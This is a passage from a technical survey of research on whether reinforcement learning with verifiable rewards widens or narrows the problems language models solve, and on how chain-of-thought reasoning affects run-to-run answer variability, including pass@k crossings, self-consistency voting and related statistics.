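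The same result follows from the sharpening argument, so the proof does not favor either view. The proof also assumes that valid chains of reasoning reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones, and this assumption can be false for individual questions. RLVR can also make a model dependably reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In the researchers' own training run, the success rate on most of the easier training questions was close to 1 after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning.

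Others object that most RLVR runs are too short. *ProRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps and concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. A follow-up, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025), reports that the gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps and attributes this to sampling too few answers per prompt. An update raises the probability of sampled correct answers and lowers that of sampled wrong ones. Because probabilities must add up to one, the update also changes the probabilities of unsampled answers, and a correct one may become less likely. An answer with probability 0.01 is absent from 85% of samples of 16, but from only 0.6% of samples of 512.

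When Liu and colleagues increased the samples per prompt from 16 to 512, the stalled model began to improve again in mathematics. But their theory covers only a single update on a single prompt, so training on one prompt could still harm performance on another. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 samples to 32, which raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

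*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@k could fall even if training adds solutions. Suppose one of eight sampled answers to a training problem is correct. If the true success rate is 1/8, pass@256 differs from 1 only in the fifteenth decimal place. Further updates can barely raise it, but they still concentrate probability on the answers the model already favours. The true rate may be much lower than 1/8, so some of these problems have room to improve, but the argument holds for most.

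Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number were no longer solved. Chance accounts for part of both changes, because a rare solution may appear in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next. The extra training did harm here, so training longer on the same problems is not enough to expand what a model can solve.

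### Testing whether the curves cross

Both sides of this dispute accept that the pass@k curves of the trained and starting models cross. Yang, a statistician at Texas A&M University, tested whether the data support that. D(k) is the trained model's pass@k minus the starting model's on the same questions. The curves cross if D is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k, so a crossing is a property of the whole curve and can't be established from a single k.

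Neighbouring values rise and fall together, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing, and a correction for 128 unrelated tests would be too strict. Yang instead calculates a band that contains the entire curve with 95% confidence. The procedure repeatedly assigns each question a random weight, applies it at every k, and records how far the curve moves. The data support a crossing only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

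The limit on answer length can create or hide a crossing, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with RLVR, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems under three length limits.

| Token limit | Starting model's answers that hit the limit | Trained model's answers that hit the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
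| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible but unsupported crossing |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported crossing |

The starting model tends to write longer answers, so a tight token limit prevents more of its successes. In a programming test with a 2,000-token limit, however, the trained models hit the limit more often and scored lower than the starting model at every k.

Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four show a visible crossing between k = 25 and k = 74. Only one of the nine passes the test, and it does so narrowly, because the upper edge of its band dips below zero by less than 0.1 percentage points. None passes after correction for the number of models tested.

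This does not refute the claim that base models overtake trained ones, because the tests had little power. With 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, the test would detect a loss of the size estimated for ProRL only 21% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 8,000 problems.

A cleaner comparison used 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 answers to each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Its starting models had already been fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so they were not strictly base models.

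| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, first loss between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first loss between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Crossings therefore occur in some models trained with RLVR, but not in all. ProRL's result is some evidence against the view that prolonged training removes them. It is unclear whether size explains the difference between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, because their training recipes also differ. No pass@k comparison described here includes a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest current models is an open question.

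### Questions that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang then looked at how training affected individual questions. The starting model solved each of two AIME'24 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. When Yang split the 128 attempts into halves, the model solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

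Divergence of this kind can lower pass@k while average accuracy rises. Suppose two questions both start at p = 0.01, which gives each a 0.92 probability of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training then raises the first to p = 0.05 and lowers the second to p = 0.0001. Average accuracy rises from 1% to 2.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 0.92 to about 0.51, because the first question's pass@256 rises only to about 1 while the second's falls to 0.025.

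Most hard questions improved in Yang's data. The losses came from 2% to 3% of questions in the pairs of models whose curves crossed. DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 of the 1,060 problems go from at least one success to none in 128 attempts. The differences at k = 128 imply that DeepScaleR also solved 12 problems that its starting model never solved, and ProRL solved 11. In a practical sense, training added some solutions but removed more.

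Yang reports that the crossings disappear when the 33 lost problems are removed. At k = 128 this must happen, because removing the losses leaves only gains. Some of the zeros are also due to chance, since a model that still solves a question 1 time in 128 on average has a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts.

The answers themselves are better evidence that many of these questions are locked, meaning that training has fixed the model on a wrong answer. Over 99% of the attempts finished normally with a readable answer. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on equally hard questions that the model still solved. On about half of the questions, that answer was also the starting model's most common mistake. In an earlier test of ProRL, 13 of 22 locked problems were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts.

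Yang also tried to get ProRL to solve nine locked problems by starting its answer with part of a correct chain of thought. Given the first 128 tokens, ProRL failed in all 288 attempts. Even with 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution in many cases, it succeeded in only 44 of 256. On one geometry problem, the trained model identified the overlap between regions that the correct answer depends on, but then left it out of its reasoning. It gave the same wrong fraction in 125 of 128 attempts.

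The effect on reliability depends on how someone uses the model. Training helps a user who asks once, because the average success rate is higher and the model now answers many questions correctly nearly every time. A user who can check answers and retry may do worse with the trained model. The starting model would solve the locked AIME problem within 20 attempts with probability 0.90, whereas the trained model failed all 128 attempts. Majority voting cannot help when the most common answer is wrong. If failures are detectable, keeping the starting model as a fallback would solve some of the questions that the trained model fails.

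Outcome consistency is misleading for the two AIME problems. It rises from 0.61 to 1, the maximum, on the problem the model now always fails. It falls from 0.61 to 0.41 on the problem the model now solves 82% of the time, because the results vary more than when the model nearly always failed.

### GRPO and supervised fine-tuning from the same base

Public models differ in their data, objectives and length of training, so Yang also trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four were trained with GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these used groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers per prompt, and the fourth used groups of 4 with a KL penalty one tenth as strong. The fifth version was trained with SFT on 1,405 problems with reference solutions. Yang tested all five on 3,000 new problems, sampling 256 answers per problem and 4,096 more for each of the 700 hardest.

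| Training | First k at which it trails the base model | Lead at k = 4,096 (problems out of 3,000) | 95% band for that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, weaker penalty | 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| SFT | Never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

All four GRPO versions fall behind the base model near k = 200 and stay behind, but the test confirms a crossing only for groups of 8. The four results are not independent, since they share a base model and a set of questions. SFT stays ahead of the base model throughout. At k = 1, however, GRPO with groups of 8 gained 23 points, compared with 12 for SFT.

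The number of different final answers fell accordingly, from an average of 18.2 per problem for the base model to 8.6 for SFT and between 4.0 and 4.4 for the GRPO versions. This is compatible with the earlier finding that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model preserves most of the model's variety in meaning, because explanations can differ even when they end in the same number.

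SFT had an advantage in this comparison because its reference solutions contained information that the base model may not have had. GRPO learned only from the model's own attempts and a grade for each. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast with distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's answers. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. The source of the training text may therefore matter more than the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

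### Whether every gain has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tries to prove that losses of this kind are unavoidable. In this model of RLVR, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, using strategy j with probability wⱼ on every question. If strategy j solves question x with probability qₓⱼ, the success rate on that question is

pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼ qₓⱼ

Training multiplies each strategy's probability wⱼ by an exponential of its average success, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, much like the KL-regularised optimum for individual answers. The central assumption is that each strategy solves some questions that no other strategy can. Making one strategy more common makes at least one other less common, which lowers the success rate on the questions that only the less common strategy can solve. Every gain in pass@1 therefore comes with a lower success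 rate on some question.

For example, suppose algebra always solves 70% of the questions, a geometric method always solves the other 30%, and neither works on the other's questions. A model that uses algebra on 60% of attempts and geometry on the rest has a pass@1 of 0.54. If training raises algebra's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 0.66, but the success rate per attempt on the geometric questions falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and overall pass@5 falls from 0.97 to 0.82.

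The theorem no longer applies when strategies overlap enough. Being the best strategy for some question is not sufficient, as Liu shows with these success rates:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each strategy is best for exactly one question. A model that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the rest has success rates of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5 on the three questions. Switching entirely to strategy 3 gives 0.96, 0.96 and 1. The success rate doesn't fall on any question, and the average rises from 0.80 to 0.97.

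A loss on some question also does not have to produce a crossing. In Liu's model, a crossing requires that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest questions. In simulations of the model, all 400 cases that met this condition had a crossing, and none of the 400 that violated it did. Yang's results for the 7-billion-parameter models could be cases that violate the condition, although nobody has measured those models' strategies.

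Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model solves. This follows largely from the set-up, in which training can only reweight existing strategies. The set-up also uses the same weights for every question, whereas a real model can learn to use geometry on geometry problems and algebra elsewhere. Liu proves that if each question had its own independent weights, exact training would never lower success on any of them. Real networks lie between these two cases, since questions share weights but the model can distinguish many of them. Yang's pattern of many gains and a few complete losses would fit this partial sharing.

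The same equations describe entropy collapse, the fall in output entropy that often accompanies RLVR. Earlier work found that average reward R and entropy H tend to follow R = b − a·exp(H), for positive constants a and b. Reward approaches a ceiling as entropy falls, so the model gains accuracy by losing variety. Liu derives a more general version that replaces exp(H) with exp(H/κ), where κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best. In this version, H is the entropy over strategies, which can fall while entropy per token rises, so researchers who measure only next-token entropy may miss the collapse.

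Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's lower entropy explains its lower coverage by raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but it remained below the base model's. Raising the temperature does not change how tokens rank, so it cannot reverse what training did to a locked question. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower than without the penalty.

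### Training for success over several attempts

A developer who wants broad coverage can reward it directly, for example by training for pass@k. The value of a small increase in a question's success rate p is then the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8 this is 7.5 at p = 0.01 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, whereas under ordinary RLVR the increase is worth the same at both. Rewarding pass@k therefore shifts training towards hard questions. But hard questions rarely produce a correct answer to learn from. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight answers contain only failures, and standard GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same reward.

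Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Such updates can only make those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew as the success rate rose. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem can still contribute to coverage and uses that estimate to direct training. It improved average pass@k over a wide range of k.

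Liu cites another attempt, in which Zhou added a method for preserving diversity to GRPO. On Omni-MATH, ordinary GRPO scored 14.9 points higher than its 7-billion-parameter base model at k = 1 and 0.8 points lower at k = 256. The modified version did better than GRPO at every k tested and stayed ahead of the base model up to k = 256. Yang's test might not confirm a deficit as small as 0.8 points, so the modified version's higher pass@1 is more convincing than the fact that it never fell behind the base model.

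These methods treat attempts as independent. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) train models to succeed within K successive attempts, where a checker reports each failure and the next attempt can build on it. Rewarding each attempt separately puts too much weight on the early ones, because an early success adds nothing if a later attempt would have succeeded anyway. Their method multiplies each attempt's reward signal by the estimated probability that all later attempts would fail. With two attempts and a 40% chance that the second succeeds, the first attempt gets a weight of 0.6.

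When the model had two attempts at each mathematics problem, this weighting led it to solve the most problems, mainly because it corrected more of its first mistakes. Equal weights improved the first attempt more and led to the fewest attempts on average, so they may suit a service where each retry is expensive.

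## Whether chain-of-thought reasoning steadies the answer

A model that reasons before answering samples hundreds or thousands of extra tokens, and two runs can diverge at any of them. But once the reasoning is finished, the final answer usually varies little. Some researchers have found less run-to-run variation with reasoning and others have found more, partly because they made different comparisons. Some added a request for reasoning to the prompt, some compared a model trained to reason with one that was not, and some switched off reasoning in a model trained to use it.

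### Certain after the reasoning, uncertain before it

As before, the probability of an answer is a sum over chains of thought, P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r). Let q be the probability of a correct answer once a particular chain is complete. The success rate p on the question is the average of q over all chains, and the law of total variance divides the run-to-run variance into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

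E[q(1 − q)] is the uncertainty that remains after the model has written its chain, and Var(q) is the variation between chains. Reasoning usually makes the remaining uncertainty small, because a chain that ends with "so the total is 18" leaves little doubt about the answer. Var(q) can be small or large.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time when it answers directly. Suppose also that when it reasons first, it answers correctly 99% of the time if its reasoning is sound and 1% of the time if its reasoning is flawed.

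| | p | Variance left after the chain | Variance between chains | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.900 | | | 0.090 |
| Reasoning, 98% of chains sound | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| Reasoning, 60% of chains sound | 0.598 | 0.010 | 0.230 | 0.240 |

In both reasoning cases, the answer is 99% certain once the chain is finished. Yet reasoning cuts the total variance to a third in one case and nearly triples it in the other, so in theory it can either lower or raise the variance.

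A model that becomes more certain as it writes is not necessarily consistent from run to run. If the chance of a correct final answer is 0.6 at some point in a chain, each possible next token may move that chance up or down, but the probability-weighted average of the new values is still 0.6. The average over all chains therefore stays at its starting value from the first token to the last. Within each chain, the chance drifts towards 0 or 1, so the runs end up further apart.

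Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured this drift by cutting a chain off at successive points and sampling 128 continuations from each. They call the share of continuations that reached the right answer the potential. They prove that the potential rises on average along chains that end correctly. But on AIME 2024 problems that the models did not always solve, it rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of the correct chains, depending on the model. In some chains it dropped sharply when the model pursued an approach that did not work, then recovered. Bachmann and colleagues write that such drops are more common in reasoning models, but their figures are mixed. Sharp drops appeared in 18% of correct chains from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and 41% from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 33% and 40% from two non-reasoning Llama models.

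During chain-of-thought reasoning, a model's chance of answering correctly can stay steady while its most likely answer changes. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the probability of every final answer, right or wrong, after every 16 tokens of reasoning. They tested 16 open-weight models on school mathematics, algebra and science questions. Instruction-tuned models had fewer plausible answers than their base versions, switched between them less often, and settled earlier on one that kept at least 80% of the probability. A higher temperature increased the number of plausible answers and delayed settling.

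These results fit the view that post-training steadies reasoning, but the evidence is indirect. The measure of plausible answers averages over the whole chain, while run-to-run variation depends on the answer distribution before the first reasoning token. Instruction tuning also raised accuracy, which by itself can narrow the distribution. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues report that chains varied more within one combination of model and benchmark than between models or between benchmarks. But they sampled only one chain per question, so that variation includes differences between easy and hard questions as well as between runs.

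### Long reasoning and steadier scores

Yang and colleagues, who measured the branching factor, argue that long reasoning makes answers more stable. They tested six models on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU at a temperature of 0.6. The two reasoning models are Llama models fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for a single answer and for majority votes, estimated by resampling the recorded answers. The accuracies come from the cautious setting in the decoder test described earlier, which did not include the larger reasoning model.

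| Model | Accuracy (%) | Single answer | Vote of 3 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B reasoning | | 14.3 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 70B Instruct | 78.5 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| 70B base | 78.0 | 27.8 | 19.5 | 9.2 |
| 8B reasoning | 66.3 | 27.1 | 20.9 | 9.1 |
| 8B Instruct | 63.0 | 31.5 | 24.6 | 12.9 |
| 8B base | 54.0 | 36.4 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

These values are too large to describe the average score on 200 questions, because the standard deviation of that average cannot exceed 3.5 points if the answers are independent. They presumably describe the variation on a single question, averaged over questions.

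At each size, the reasoning model varied least. The most convincing comparison in the table, however, is between the 70-billion-parameter base and Instruct models. The Instruct model's standard deviation is 41% lower, and the half-point difference in accuracy is too small to explain that. This is good evidence that post-training can reduce run-to-run variation separately from its effect on the average.

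The evidence that reasoning reduces variance is weaker. The larger reasoning model's standard deviation is 12% below that of the Instruct model, but higher accuracy could explain this. If standard deviation were proportional to √[A(1 − A)], where A is average accuracy, an accuracy of about 85% for the reasoning model would account for the whole difference. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the same calculation predicts that the reasoning model's higher accuracy would lower the standard deviation by 2%, but the measured reduction is 14%. Something besides average accuracy therefore seems to matter for the smaller models, although the calculation is rough because it ignores how accuracy varies across questions.

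Even a reduction in variance at equal accuracy would not show that the reasoning caused it. The reasoning models have different weights from the Instruct models, and fine-tuning on one teacher's outputs could make their answers more uniform whether or not they write a long chain of thought. The decoder test also prompted every model to work step by step, so it compares long, trained reasoning with shorter, prompted reasoning.

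Yang and colleagues argue that a long chain of thought steadies the answer because the branching factor falls as a text gets longer, leaving few plausible continuations by the time the model answers. But their own control weakens this explanation. When they compared outputs at equal lengths, the reasoning models had a lower branching factor even in the first tokens, before length could have any effect. This suggests that training is a large part of the cause. The control covers only the branching factor, and nobody applied it to the standard deviations in the table.

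The branching factor also predicts those standard deviations less well than Yang and colleagues suggest. Both reasoning models have a branching factor of 1.23, but single answers from the smaller one vary almost twice as much. Even when a model is choosing between very few tokens, the choice may determine whether its answer is right.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of the smaller reasoning model's answers and sampled new continuations. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they interpret as a sign that the model had committed to one line of reasoning. But if the beginnings are ordinary samples and the continuations come from the same model with the same settings, the combined texts have exactly the same distribution as ordinary answers, so average accuracy should stay the same. The drop must come from some other difference, such as the choice of beginnings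 or the decoder settings, so it is not good evidence that late branching harms the answer.

### Prompts that raise the average but lower perfect scores

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, changed only the prompt. They asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, 25 times per condition. They told the models to answer directly without explanation in one condition and to think step by step in another.

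Among the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for step-by-step work raised average accuracy by 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). The share of questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 runs did not always rise with it. That share fell by 17.2 points for Gemini Pro 1.5 (34 of the 198 questions), and also fell significantly for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. It did not change significantly for GPT-4o, and it rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose average accuracy rose by 11.7 points.

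Meincke and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts can help with hard questions but also cause occasional errors on easy ones. A score that requires 25 correct answers in 25 runs is very sensitive to such errors. If a question's success rate falls from 1 to 0.95, the model answers it correctly in all 25 runs only 0.95²⁵, or 28%, of the time. If the rate fell by that amount on 47 questions, the expected loss would be 34 perfect scores, the same as the loss for Gemini Pro 1.5. Average accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 points, which gains on other questions could easily outweigh.

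Suppose p falls from 1 to 0.95 on half of a benchmark's questions and rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on the other half, which are hard.

| | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Questions right in all 25 runs | 50.0% | 13.9% |
| Within-question variance | 0.045 | 0.149 |
| Its share of the total variance | 18% | 75% |

In this example the prompt makes the model much better on average but much less consistent. Most of the extra variance comes from hard questions that the model used to get wrong nearly every time, while the fall in perfect scores comes entirely from the easy ones. A drop in the 25-out-of-25 score alone can't be used to tell how much the total run-to-run variance has changed. The drop could even have a trivial cause. If longer replies failed to state a readable answer 1% of the time, 22% of otherwise perfect questions would lose their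 perfect score.

The step-by-step version in the example is clearly better for someone who can sample several answers, because a majority vote would get nearly all of the easy questions right. It would also get the hard ones right if their wrong answers were spread over several options. For someone who needs only one answer, on questions the model already handles, the direct version is better.

Meincke and colleagues also tested three reasoning models. These models already reason before answering, so the results show the effect of adding a step-by-step instruction, not the effect of reasoning itself. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in every run fell by 13.1 points, and the share it answered correctly in at least 90% of runs fell by 7.1 points. The drop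 at the 90% threshold suggests that the success rate on some questions fell well below 95%, since a question with a 95% success rate would still meet that threshold about 87% of the time.

Many models without built-in reasoning write out some steps unprompted. A step-by-step prompt therefore shows a smaller effect when the baseline is an ordinary question than when it is an instruction to answer at once. Telling a model to give only the answer can also reduce accuracy by preventing reasoning it would otherwise write out.

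How a prompt asks for reasoning seems to matter less than whether the model reasons at all. Meincke and colleagues found negligible differences between versions of the prompt. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested five styles on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning, differential diagnosis and Bayesian reasoning. Similarity in meaning between answers was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every style and both models. The styles still differed significantly, and with GPT-5 three of them gave more consistent answers than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These scores come from text embeddings, so 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the answers made the same recommendation.

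### Reasoning about questions with no right answer

Reasoning can also make answers vary more when there is no correct answer for different chains of thought to reach. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) had models rate 71 items from two personality questionnaires on a scale of 1 to 5. They ran the questionnaires 250 times per model, or 70 times for Claude models, and calculated the standard deviation of each item's ratings.

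Reasoning generally increased this variation in ratings. Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, gave more varied ratings with reasoning than without it. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight family with adjustable reasoning effort, ratings varied more at each higher level of effort. But reasoning also usually raised the probability that models assigned to the rating they gave. This probability did not change significantly for DeepSeek and was unavailable for Claude.

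The sum over chains shows how this combination, which Tosato and colleagues call paradoxical, can occur. Suppose a model that answers directly rates an item 4 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, giving a standard deviation of 0.3. If the model reasons first, half of its chains might lead to a 4 and half to a 2, each with almost no doubt about the rating. The model is then more certain in each run, but the standard deviation across runs is 1. A confidence score calculated after the reasoning measures P(a | x, r) for one chain, so it does not capture the variation between chains.

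It is unclear how much of the increase comes from sampling alone. Tosato and colleagues shuffled the order of the items in every run and left the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so the context for each rating also varied between runs. Reasoning may have made the models more sensitive to that context. Repeating the questionnaire in one fixed order would separate the two effects. The DeepSeek comparison is between V3 and R1, which were trained differently, so the difference between them is not due to reasoning alone.

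*CAPE* (2025), another study of personality tests, describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which often wrote several speculative lines of thought about a simple item and became less consistent in its ratings. It is reasonable to expect the same in other tasks where good arguments point in different directions, such as moral dilemmas or close editorial decisions. A personality questionnaire is weak evidence about those tasks, though, because many of its items describe human experiences and the model may have no settled answer for reasoning to reach.

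### Switching off trained reasoning

If the reasoning format itself narrowed a model's answers, removing the reasoning should restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3 Think, whose training they had followed from the base model. They compared its normal output with replies that began with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer directly.

Accuracy fell on all six tasks with checkable answers.

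| Task | Fall in accuracy without reasoning |
|---|---|
| Following instructions about form (IFEval) | 8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 20% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 28% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | 32% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 32% |

Variety of meaning, measured by embedding distance, recovered little or not at all at each of the three training stages. The largest gains were 0.025 on IFEval, compared with a loss of 0.153 since the base model, and 0.046 on story prompts. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training had built the loss of variety into the weights and that the reasoning format did not cause it. The Instruct model supports this conclusion because it answers directly and its answers are about as uniform, although it started from a Think checkpoint.

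The conclusion applies to variety of meaning, not to how often the final answer changes. Two solutions that end in different numbers can have nearly identical embeddings. The diversity score based on contradiction is more sensitive to such differences, and without reasoning it rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the rise to a greater variety of wrong answers. By this measure, reasoning steadied the answers in mathematics, probably by making more of them correct.

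The test is also limited evidence about prompting. Olmo 3 Think was trained to answer after a long chain of reasoning, and, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, its training did not cover answering after an empty block. Its poor performance without reasoning therefore does not show how an ordinary model would respond to a request for reasoning. Meincke and colleagues found that such a request raised average accuracy but reduced the number of perfect scores in several models. Users should therefore not expect more varied ideas from turning off a reasoning model's reasoning, or assume that a step-by-step prompt will make an ordinary model's answers steadier.

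### Passing one model's reasoning to another

A more direct way to measure how strongly a chain determines the answer is to give the same chain to different models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, put one model's reasoning into the reasoning blocks of five others and checked whether they gave the same answer. They first used another language model to delete any explicit statement of the answer, so the five models could not simply copy it.

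On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for clinical values calculated from patient notes, agreement between the models rose from 25% without shared reasoning to as much as 66% with it. Part of the increase was agreement on wrong answers. A flawed chain can therefore still lead several models to the same answer, which is consistent with the small uncertainty that remains once the chain is given. The same effect can also be useful. Bachmann and colleagues found that a weaker model could solve competition problems it had previously failed when given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's chain.

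Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning and tested these two models' reasoning on the other five models before and after the training.

| Source of the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| The same model, after | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
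| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same model, after | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Reasoning from the trained Llama model made the readers both more accurate and more consistent. Reasoning from the trained DeepSeek model more than tripled their agreement, to an average of 39% of pairs, but did not improve their accuracy. The readers were correct only 29% of the time on average, so at most 29% of pairs could have agreed on the correct answer, and at least 10% must have agreed on a wrong one.

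Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's reasoning more decisive without making it correct more often. The experiment tested how different readers respond to a given chain, not how much the chains vary, so it does not show that the trained model became steadier from run to run. It also used only two small models and one set of medical calculations.

Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly on this benchmark. The five readers averaged 29% with an empty reasoning block and 32% to 33% with their own reasoning. The difference was much larger for Olmo 3 Think in mathematics and programming, so how much a reasoning model depends on its chain varies by task and model.

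### Voting over chains

If most of the variation lies between chains, sampling several chains and combining their answers should reduce it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting over chains under the name self-consistency, with 40 chains per question. The vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability, summed over all chains.

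The most probable answer need not come from the most probable chain of reasoning. Suppose one chain has probability 0.30 and leads to 18, while four others have probability 0.175 each and all lead to 26. A decoder that returned the most probable chain would answer 18, even though 26 has a total probability of 0.70. Greedy decoding can make this mistake because it follows one chain and doesn't add up the probabilities of all the chains that lead to each answer.

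On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. A version of GPT-3 also gained 17.9 points, but UL2-20B, a much smaller model that solved just 4.1% of the problems with greedy decoding, gained only 3.2. When the whole procedure was repeated ten times, PaLM's score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's average probability per token, and accuracy barely changed (74.1%). The model gave nearly the same probability to right and wrong chains, so agreement between chains was a better guide to the right answer than the probability of a single chain.

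These results date from a period when the best models still failed many school maths problems. Voting adds little once a single answer is almost always right, as the near-zero gain for Olmo 3 Think on GSM8K shows. But voting can still steady a model's answers without long reasoning. In the MMLU test by Yang and colleagues, voting over eight answers reduced the standard deviation of the 70-billion-parameter base model from 27.8 to 13.2, slightly below that of a single answer from the reasoning model.

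Counting votes works poorly for programs and proofs, because two correct solutions rarely match word for word. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, replace the count with a new probability distribution. If m(a) is the total probability of answer a over all chains, they sample from

P_K(a) = m(a)ᴷ / Σ m(b)ᴷ

where the sum runs over all possible answers b. For a whole number K, m(a)ᴷ is the probability that K independent chains all lead to a, so the formula favours answers that separate lines of reasoning support. With K = 1 it leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and as K grows it approaches the result of a majority vote with unlimited samples.

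An existing method called power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete text, including its reasoning, to a power. In the example with 18 and 26, squaring the probability of each chain increases the share of 18 from 30% to 42%, because 18 has the most probable single chain. Squaring the total probability of each answer reduces that share to 16%. Both methods concentrate the output, but only squaring the totals concentrates it on 26, the answer with the most support.

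Calculating m(a) exactly would require every possible chain, so Arzhantsev and colleagues approximate it. They sample multiple chains and then generate a single answer token by token, choosing tokens that are probable after several of those chains. With Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, this method gave better results than power sampling in mathematics and programming and ran up to 38 times faster. It was the most accurate method they tested for programming and came close to majority voting in mathematics.

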